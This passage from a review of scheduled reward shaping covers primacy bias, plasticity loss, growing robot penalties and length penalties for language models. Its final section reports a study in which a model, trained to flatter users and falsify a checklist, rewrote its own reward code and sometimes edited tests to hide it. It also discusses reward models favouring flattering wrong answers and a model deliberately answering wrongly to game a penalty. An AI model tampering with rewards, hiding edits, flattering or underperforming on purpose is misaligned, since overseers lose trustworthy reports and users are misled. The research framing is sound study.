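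Storing the task reward separately from the bonus prevents this, as it does when the bonus's weight falls over time. PPO avoids the problem because it discards its data after each update, but old bonuses can still affect its value estimates until it relearns those estimates.

Even with corrected rewards, the agent uses early transitions more often than late ones. If it samples uniformly from everything stored so far, then over a million-step run it samples a transition from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

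### Too much training on early data

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In an extreme test, a SAC agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot for 100 steps, was updated 100,000 times on those data, and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps, whereas an identical agent without the extra updates learned normally.

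A second experiment tested whether such an agent fails because its data are bad. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which performed poorly. They then gave all of its stored data to a new agent with the same settings but a fresh network, and the new agent rapidly improved to near the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the first agent performed poorly because of what its network had learned.

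As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's parameters to new random values and keep the replay buffer. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, with Atari scores scaled so that 1 is human level.

| Agent and tasks | No resets | With resets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 | 26% |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 | 31% |
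| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | 569 | 762 | 34% |

The experiments used 20 random seeds for each Atari game and 10 for each robot task, with the best number of updates per step chosen for both versions. The confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two algorithms. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and at 32 updates they more than doubled SAC's score. Emptying the buffer as well greatly reduced performance, since the new network then had nothing to learn from.

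In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three robot tasks for a million steps, with five seeds per setting, and added noise to the robot's observations or its actions. Resetting all networks every 200,000 steps improved the results on the two harder tasks. The advantage grew with observation noise but not with action noise, though on one of the harder tasks, a walking humanoid, it had disappeared at the highest level of observation noise.

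They also measured the network's ability to learn directly, by training it to fit its own current outputs plus random offsets. The score is the share of the initial error that the network removes in a fixed number of updates. It fell most early in training. In the hardest settings, however, failure came mainly from value estimates becoming unstable. This partly supports a rival explanation by Hussing and colleagues, who attribute primacy bias to value estimates that diverge early because the agent has tried too few actions.

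Shaping could make such instability more likely, though these experiments don't test this. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 point per step raises every value by as much as 100 points, and the network must unlearn this increase as the bonus fades. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a finding by Lyle and colleagues that fitting targets with a large offset is particularly damaging to a network's ability to learn.

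### Features left over from earlier training

A network can appear to recover completely and still do worse on new inputs. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using image classification, where they could control the data exactly. They altered the training data for the first 1,000 epochs, then trained the network on the full, correct data for 1,500 epochs.

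| Training data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random wrong labels, redrawn every epoch and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small set of images, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The fixed wrong labels most closely resemble a misleading bonus that fades to zero. The network later learned the correct labels almost perfectly, but its error on new images remained 30 per cent higher than if it had never been trained on the wrong ones.

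Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features (the aspects of an image it has learned to respond to) if they work well enough on the new data. To test this, they trained networks on data with a fixed share of errors, then on correct data. Features that were nearly useless for the correct data did little lasting harm, but moderately useful ones clearly lowered the final accuracy. If the same holds for rewards, a roughly correct shaping term could have a stronger lasting effect than an absurd one.

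The proposed remedy is distillation. A newly initialised student network learns to reproduce the old network's outputs on the current training data, then replaces it. In the image experiments, the student matched the accuracy of a network trained only on unaltered data, even though it learned from the old network's outputs rather than the true labels.

In reinforcement learning, repeatedly distilling PPO agents into new networks during training improved performance in a maze of connected rooms over 12 seeds, and on unseen levels of six video games over five runs each. In one of these, a climbing game, performance improved only on the unseen levels and not on the training levels, as one would expect if the new network had learned better features. The paper presents these results as curves, without summary numbers.

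Distillation would not solve the problem of the rare action, however, because the student copies the old policy's action probabilities. If the old policy took the better action one time in a thousand, the student starts out doing the same.

### Loss of plasticity over long training

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. Over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

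A control experiment kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode, and most units in the network had become inactive. Long training can therefore damage a network even if the task does not change. If an agent learns badly after long shaping, a researcher needs to compare it with an agent trained for equally long on the task reward before blaming the shaping.

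Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss with continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising a few of the least-used units, combined with a small penalty on large weights. With this method, performance under constant friction was still rising at the end of training. The penalty alone slowed the decline, but kept the weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour.

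They note that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. In one image experiment, they added classes five at a time, and the network did better than a freshly trained one until it had learned about 40 classes, but was 5 per cent less accurate by the time it had learned all 100. A single fade is a small change by comparison, so these results are only weak evidence that it would do noticeable harm.

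The problem seems to depend on the kind of network. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that linear function approximation, which includes tables as a special case, can keep learning without losing plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of an ordinary network's ability to learn new features. Pham and colleagues' Atari schedule instead lowered the learning rate to zero along with the bonus.

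### Data the agent never collected

Nikishin and colleagues' new agent succeeded because the old agent's data already contained what it needed. Early shaping can also keep an agent away from the useful part of a task. Suppose a shaping term has taught an agent to turn left at a junction, but the goal lies to the right, behind ten choices between two doors. A wrong door ends the episode. If the agent acts at random one time in ten, it turns right in 5 per cent of episodes. Its chance of then guessing all ten doors correctly is 1 in 1,024, so it finds the goal about once in 20,000 episodes.

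A new network trained on this agent's buffer would learn nothing about the goal either. If it turned left and right equally often, it would find the goal about once in 2,000 episodes, which is better but still slow. In such a task, the agent needs an incentive to explore the right-hand side, such as an exploration bonus or a better shaping term.

An agent that fails to explore and one that fails to learn from what it finds can show the same lack of progress. Nikishin and colleagues examined an agent that made no progress in a task with rare rewards, which would usually suggest a lack of exploration. They found from its replay buffer that it had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of episodes but had failed to learn from them.

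### Which experiments change the reward

Most of this evidence concerns changes to something other than the reward. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), for example, studies environments whose dynamics drift gradually while the reward function stays the same.

| Study | What the researchers vary | Does the reward function change during training? |
|---|---|---|
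| Igl and colleagues | Images and labels; in the games, whether they distil the network | No |
| Nikishin and colleagues | Amount of training on early data, and resets | No |
| Dohare and colleagues | Friction | No |
| *Fast and Slow Successor Features* | Dynamics of the environment | No |
| Bordne and Biedenkapp | Noise in observations and actions | No |
| Mei and Osband | Starting policy and update rule | No |
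| Pham and colleagues | Bonus that fades to zero | Yes |

The studies that don't change the reward show that early training can have lasting effects on a network, but not how large the effects of a temporary shaping term are. Pham and colleagues state that fading out the shaping term "does not undo earlier shaped updates" or recover the parameters of an agent trained without shaping. However, different parameters can produce equally good behaviour.

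In their small tasks with reversed guidance, the agents almost recovered after a fast fade, so there is little sign of a lasting effect. When Forbes and colleagues faded out a bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents lost useful behaviour as the bonus disappeared. Shaped behaviour therefore doesn't always persist, even when it is useful.

The experiment with the failing agent's data could be adapted to test shaping directly. A researcher would train an agent until its bonus reached zero, then train three copies of it further on the task reward. One copy would continue unchanged, and another would get a new network but keep the old data, with the bonuses removed. The third would keep its network but choose more evenly among its actions for a while. If only the new network did well, the old network was probably at fault. If choosing more evenly was enough, the agent had merely stopped trying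 the better action. If both changes failed but a new agent with new data succeeded, the old data were probably the problem. Agents trained from the start on the task reward alone, for the same total time, would show how much of any damage was due to long training.

Such a test would also show whether a single reset at the end of a fade is worthwhile. Nikishin and colleagues found that one reset was sometimes enough to improve performance, and that agents with a full buffer often recovered within a few thousand steps. After shaping, a reset would discard the old policy and value estimates but keep the experience that shaping helped the agent collect. The program would have to remove the old bonuses from the buffer first, or the new network would learn them again.

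## Reward terms phased in for robots and language models

Engineers who train robots and language models often wait until the agent has learned the basic task before adding a reward term that they want to keep, such as a penalty for wasted effort or for long answers. This is the opposite of the fades described so far, which remove temporary guidance. Engineers rarely claim policy invariance for these schedules, because they want the added term to change what the agent does.

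### Penalties that grow while a robot learns to walk

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and then ran them on the real machine. One part of the reward measured how closely the robot followed a commanded speed and direction. Other parts penalised high joint torque and speed, among other things. When these penalties were held constant, the robot moved unnaturally if they were low and learned to stand still if they were high.

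A robot can get stuck standing still even when walking is optimal. In an invented example, standing still scores 0 points per second. An untrained robot can manage only a clumsy gait, which earns 0.5 points for following the command and loses 1 for effort, for a total of −0.5. A good gait earns 1 point and loses 0.6, so it scores highest at +0.4, but the robot has to go through the clumsy gait to learn it. If the effort penalty is reduced to 30 per cent of its full weight, the clumsy gait scores +0.2, which gives the robot an incentive to start walking.

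Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied every penalty not directly tied to the objective by a factor c. It started at 0.3, and after each training iteration the program replaced c with c^0.997. After n iterations, c is 0.3 raised to the power 0.997ⁿ, which is 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.5 after about 184 and 0.9 after about 811. In the example, the clumsy gait earns more reward than standing as long as c is below 0.5, so the robot has about 184 iterations to improve its gait.

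They recommend choosing the starting value of c by watching whether the robot stands still in the first hundred iterations, and setting the speed of the increase so that c is about 0.9 or higher when training ends. They suspect many other rising schedules would work about as well.

Although the penalties grow, this is still a case of guidance that fades. The designers judge the finished robot on its effort as well as its speed, so the penalties at full strength are part of the task reward. Since

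−c × cost = −cost + (1 − c) × cost,

the schedule is the same as charging the full penalty from the start and refunding part of it. The refund is 70 per cent at first and shrinks towards zero. It isn't potential-based, so the guarantee for faded bonuses applies only once it reaches zero, and here it never quite does. At c = 0.9, a tenth of every penalty is still refunded when training stops. This probably matters little in practice, since the designers chose the size of the penalties by trial and error anyway.

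When Hwangbo and colleagues gave the real robot random commands, the learned controller's average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller, and it used 78 watts of mechanical power instead of 97. It also broke the robot's speed record by 25 per cent. But the existing controller was hand-designed and did not learn, so the comparison doesn't show how much the growing penalties contributed. The factor c also scaled the random disturbances in the simulation, so training became harder in two ways at once. The evidence for the schedule itself is the designers' account of what happened with constant penalties.

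### A teacher that sets the weights

A preset schedule does not adjust to how well the agent is doing. In *Reward Training Wheels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) let a second learning program, the teacher, choose the reward weights during training. Their harder task was to drive a small four-wheeled vehicle over rocky ground. The vehicle's controller, the student, earned 1,000 points for reaching a target. Four auxiliary rewards encouraged speed and progress towards the target, and discouraged stalling and tilting too far. The teacher gave each auxiliary reward a weight between 0 and 1.

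After every round of training, the teacher receives the student's task reward as its own reward and picks new weights. It is meant to base this choice on the history of earlier weights and results, but its input has seven numbers in a task with three auxiliary rewards and nine in a task with four. That is enough for only one set of weights, one set of auxiliary rewards and one measure of success, so the teacher apparently receives only the latest round's data, which doesn't show whether the student is getting better or worse.

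Wang and colleagues compared the teacher to fixed weights chosen by experts, weights that changed at random, and a conventional planner that does not learn. They also tested navigation through narrow corridors. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Corridors, simulated | Off-road, simulated | Off-road, real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.67% | 76.67% | 5 of 5 |
| Fixed expert weights | 80.32% | 34.44% | 2 of 5 |
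| Random weights | 76.15% | 12.22% | 1 of 5 |
| Planner | 71.01% | 53.33% | Not tested |

The abstract reports gains over fixed weights of 2.35 per cent in the corridors and 122.62 per cent off-road, but the first figure is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. The off-road gain is 42 percentage points, which is still large. The corridor result is close to a tie, although the agents with a teacher reached 80 per cent success about 35 per cent sooner.

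The real-vehicle test is too small to add much evidence. Seven of the ten runs with a teacher or fixed weights succeeded, and all three failures were with fixed weights. If the teacher made no difference, the failures would fall that way about 8 per cent of the time. In the off-road simulation, the vehicle tilted slightly less with fixed weights, although Wang and colleagues write that their method beat every baseline on every measure.

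The comparison does not show whether the timing of the changes mattered. Off-road, the weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32 during training, while the weights on speed and on avoiding stalls rose from just over 0.5 to 0.65. The weight on tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then fell to 0.42. Constant weights somewhere in these ranges might have worked as well. Random weights don't test this, because they differ from the teacher's weights in size as well as in timing. A better control would train some new students with the teacher's recorded sequence of weights and others with each weight fixed at its average over that sequence. If the students with fixed weights did as well, the teacher's advantage would come from the size of its weights rather than their timing.

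Wang and colleagues compare the auxiliary rewards to training wheels, which a teacher eventually takes off. In their off-road run, no weight came near zero, so the final student still learned from a mixture of task and auxiliary rewards. The mixture is probably harmless, because the target is worth 1,000 points. If the speed reward is 1 point per metre per second, with a weight of 0.65 and γ = 0.99, driving forever at the rewarded maximum of 4 metres per second is worth only 260 points.

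The margin is smaller in the corridor task, where the robot earns 20 points for reaching the target and 1 point for keeping a safe distance from obstacles. If the robot can earn the safety point at every step and γ is 0.99, staying in a safe spot forever is worth more than reaching the target whenever the safety term's weight is above 0.2. The robots reached the target in most trials, so either a time limit or a smaller effective bonus removed this incentive, or the robots had not learned to exploit it.

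### Six methods without an exact guarantee

A teacher that monitors the task reward can lower the weight of an auxiliary reward that does harm, which is a useful safeguard but does not preserve the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma's survey classifies six methods, including the one by Wang and colleagues, that add a term to the task reward and adjust it according to measured performance. None of the six has a proof that the optimal policies stay the same, either during training or in the limit. Five have no relevant formal result, and the sixth has a convergence proof that does not imply invariance. By contrast, the six methods for which Bahrpeyma accepts an exact guarantee all adjust their shaping to the agent's accumulated experience, such as its value estimates.

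He calls this an observation about the methods he reviewed, not a theorem. He found them by following citations from a few founding papers rather than searching systematically, so his counts can't be read as a survey of the field. He found no guarantee among the six, but even if they had been a random sample, up to 39 per cent of all such methods could still have one, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

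A designer could combine a teacher with potential-based shaping. The teacher could choose the weight on a potential, and the program could change that weight only between episodes or use the paired form, which removes the residual term. This would limit what the teacher could reward. Progress towards a target is easy to reward this way, with minus the distance as the potential. But if speed is the potential, the vehicle gains reward for accelerating and loses it for slowing down, so it no longer earns anything for simply driving fast.

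### Length penalties for language models

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, each response is an episode, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). On a mathematics problem, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model usually writes out its reasoning before answering, and training tends to make this reasoning longer. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy but takes more computation.

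The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025) documents a scheduled penalty for this problem. For each problem, the model writes several responses, and the program compares their lengths:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length)/(longest length − shortest length).

A correct response receives λ as an extra reward. A wrong response receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies this extra reward by a constant weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

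Suppose the model writes four responses and the weight is 1. The table shows each response's total reward, with its distance from the group average in brackets.

| Length in tokens | λ | If all four are correct | If all four are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 (+0.44) | 0 (+0.125) |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 (+0.19) | 0 (+0.125) |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 (−0.06) | 0 (+0.125) |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 (−0.56) | −0.5 (−0.375) |

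When four responses are all wrong, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so the model learns to avoid the longest. A model that fails most problems early in training therefore gets steady pressure to write less, possibly before it has discovered that longer reasoning helps it find the answer.

This may explain why the Kimi Team found in preliminary experiments that the length penalty could slow early training. They therefore trained without the penalty first, then applied it at constant strength for the rest of training. They call this a gradual warm-up, although they describe switching the penalty on all at once. They give no figures for the slowdown or for how much the switch helped.

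The formula also has no target length. If every response became half as long, the values of λ would stay the same, so the pressure to shorten does not ease as responses get shorter. It stops only when shorter responses are wrong often enough to outweigh the extra reward.

Potential-based shaping could not give a language model a lasting reason to be brief. Suppose a designer tries to subtract 0.001 points per token by using −0.001 times the number of tokens so far as the potential. Without discounting, a response of 5,000 tokens loses almost 5 points before the last step. If the terminal potential is zero, as invariance requires, the last step adds all of it back, so the shaping has no net effect on the response's total reward. A permanent length penalty is meant to change the objective, so the 1999 theorem does not apply to it.

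### When the penalty starts too early

Several other training runs suggest that the timing of a length penalty matters. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learns to write programs for graphics processors. Its developers tried the Kimi penalty on a 14-billion-parameter model. After ten training steps, the model stopped writing out any reasoning, and its reward collapsed. The account of the run doesn't mention an initial phase without the penalty, and a single run can't show whether such a phase would have prevented the collapse.

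*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment, in which a small model has to compute the product of d inputs. The researchers began reinforcement learning after either 5,000 or 50,000 iterations of pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of λ_len times the response length divided by d. When reinforcement learning began after 50,000 iterations, the model became accurate and brief. When it began after 5,000, training with the same penalty failed, although the model had learned the task from that starting point without a penalty.

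The model pre-trained for 50,000 iterations could already write correct answers of medium length, so the length penalty only had to make these more common. The model with less pre-training relied almost entirely on long responses, even after successful training without a penalty, so a length penalty mainly reduces the reward for its correct responses.

A large enough penalty would also make the wrong policy optimal for this task. If each input is 1 or −1, a model that guesses immediately is right half the time and incurs almost no penalty. A model that writes d tokens and always answers correctly receives 1 − λ_len. Guessing therefore gets a higher average reward once λ_len is clearly above 0.5, however well the model can reason. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a similar danger in ordinary mathematics problems, where a high penalty can push the reward for a long, correct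 answer towards zero, and accuracy collapses once responses become too short for the model to solve the problem.

Other methods use the model's accuracy to decide when to apply the length penalty, much as Wang and colleagues' teacher uses the student's success. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), plain length penalties often make accuracy collapse early in training. GRPO-λ therefore penalises length only on the problems where the model's responses are correct most often. Another survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes a method by Su and Cardie that continually adjusts the penalty's strength to the model's accuracy. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model with a length reward applied only to correct responses, and adapting the reward's coefficient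 during training. The report credits this approach with much shorter responses and stable training.

If low accuracy switches the length penalty off, a model could in principle gain by giving wrong answers now so that it can write long ones later. Ordinary training is unlikely to teach this, because a wrong answer loses a full point immediately and each response is credited only with its own reward, not with its effect on the penalty for future responses. The same limitation kept a Q-learning agent without a clock from waiting for a weight to fall.

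### What a comparison of schedules would have to hold fixed

The pre-training experiment compares different models under the same penalty, not different reward schedules. The evidence from Kimi k1.5 and Kevin is informal. The GRPO-λ experiments come closer to testing a schedule because they compare the method with plain penalties, but a penalty that applies to fewer problems is also smaller overall. Any improvement in training could therefore come from the timing of the penalty or from its smaller size.

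The Kimi Team's update rule shows why this distinction matters. In its ideal form, each iteration multiplies the probability of every response by exp(reward/τ), where τ is a constant that limits the size of the change, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If each response had a fixed length penalty, the final model would depend only on each response's total reward over all iterations. A hundred iterations without the penalty followed by a hundred at full strength would therefore produce the same model as two hundred at half strength.

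Real training departs from this ideal because it samples only a few responses to each problem, and every update also changes the model's behaviour on other problems. An early penalty can make long responses so rare that the model stops producing them before it has learned which ones are correct. To measure this effect, researchers would have to start with identical copies of a model, apply the same total penalty to each copy early, late or evenly over time, and then train all the copies for equally long on the same final reward.

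### Format, intermediate steps and learned rewards

Developers combine the reward for correctness with terms for format as well as length. The BlueLM developers penalise responses in the wrong format by multiplying the reward for the answer by a penalty, so a wrong answer with a reward of 0 gains nothing from good formatting. If they added a formatting bonus instead, a model could earn reward for well-formatted wrong answers.

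Rewards for intermediate steps would give a language model feedback before it reaches the final answer. The Kimi Team trained without them and without a network that estimates the value of a partial solution. They argue that using such estimates would penalize a mistaken step even if the model later corrected it, and they wanted the model to learn to correct its mistakes.

This objection concerns learning, not the optimal policy. If the program used the estimated values as a potential, the model would lose reward for a mistaken step and regain it on recovering, so the total would not change. But the negative feedback at the moment of the mistake might still discourage the model from trying risky approaches early on.

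One kind of step reward for language models has an invariance proof. Bahrpeyma describes 2024 work by Chan and colleagues that spreads the single score for a finished response over its tokens. Without discounting, this equals potential-based shaping in which the potential is the part of the score already assigned. The last step receives only the remainder, so every response keeps its original total.

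In Chan and colleagues' method, that total is only as good as the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score usually comes from a reward model, a network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. Developers may retrain the reward model as the language model changes, but this is not time-varying shaping when its score replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. Suppose a reward model gives a flattering wrong answer 0.9 and a blunt correct one 0.7. If these scores were added to a task reward of 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the correct one, the correct answer would still win, by 1.7 to 0.9. If the scores are the whole reward, the flattering answer is optimal, and no invariance theorem applies because there is no separate task reward whose optimal policies could be preserved.

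Bahrpeyma therefore limits the invariance results to methods that keep the task reward and add to it. He puts reward models in a separate class, along with systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward. In these systems, a language model writes the program that computes the reward and revises it based on the agent's performance.

### A curriculum that taught a model to cheat

The best-known evidence that early rewards can have lasting effects on a language model comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a curriculum of environments that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. In the first, it earned reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide that it had not finished its tasks. They then placed it in an environment not used in training, where it had access to the code that computed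 its reward.

The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In 7 of these, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained to be helpful but not put through the curriculum never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to cheat in the early environments. This made it tamper with its reward less often, but it did not stop. The retraining could correct the tampering only indirectly, because the model never trained in the final environment and so received no feedback on what it did there.

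The curriculum changes the environments and what the model can do in them, whereas a shaping schedule changes the weight on a term within one task. The model was also rewarded for cheating throughout the curriculum, and the retraining punished that cheating rather than just ceasing to reward it. A closer test of shaping would keep the tasks the same, add a bonus for flattering the user, and gradually reduce it to zero. Researchers could then compare how much the model flatters users, and whether it tampers with its reward, against a model that never received the bonus.
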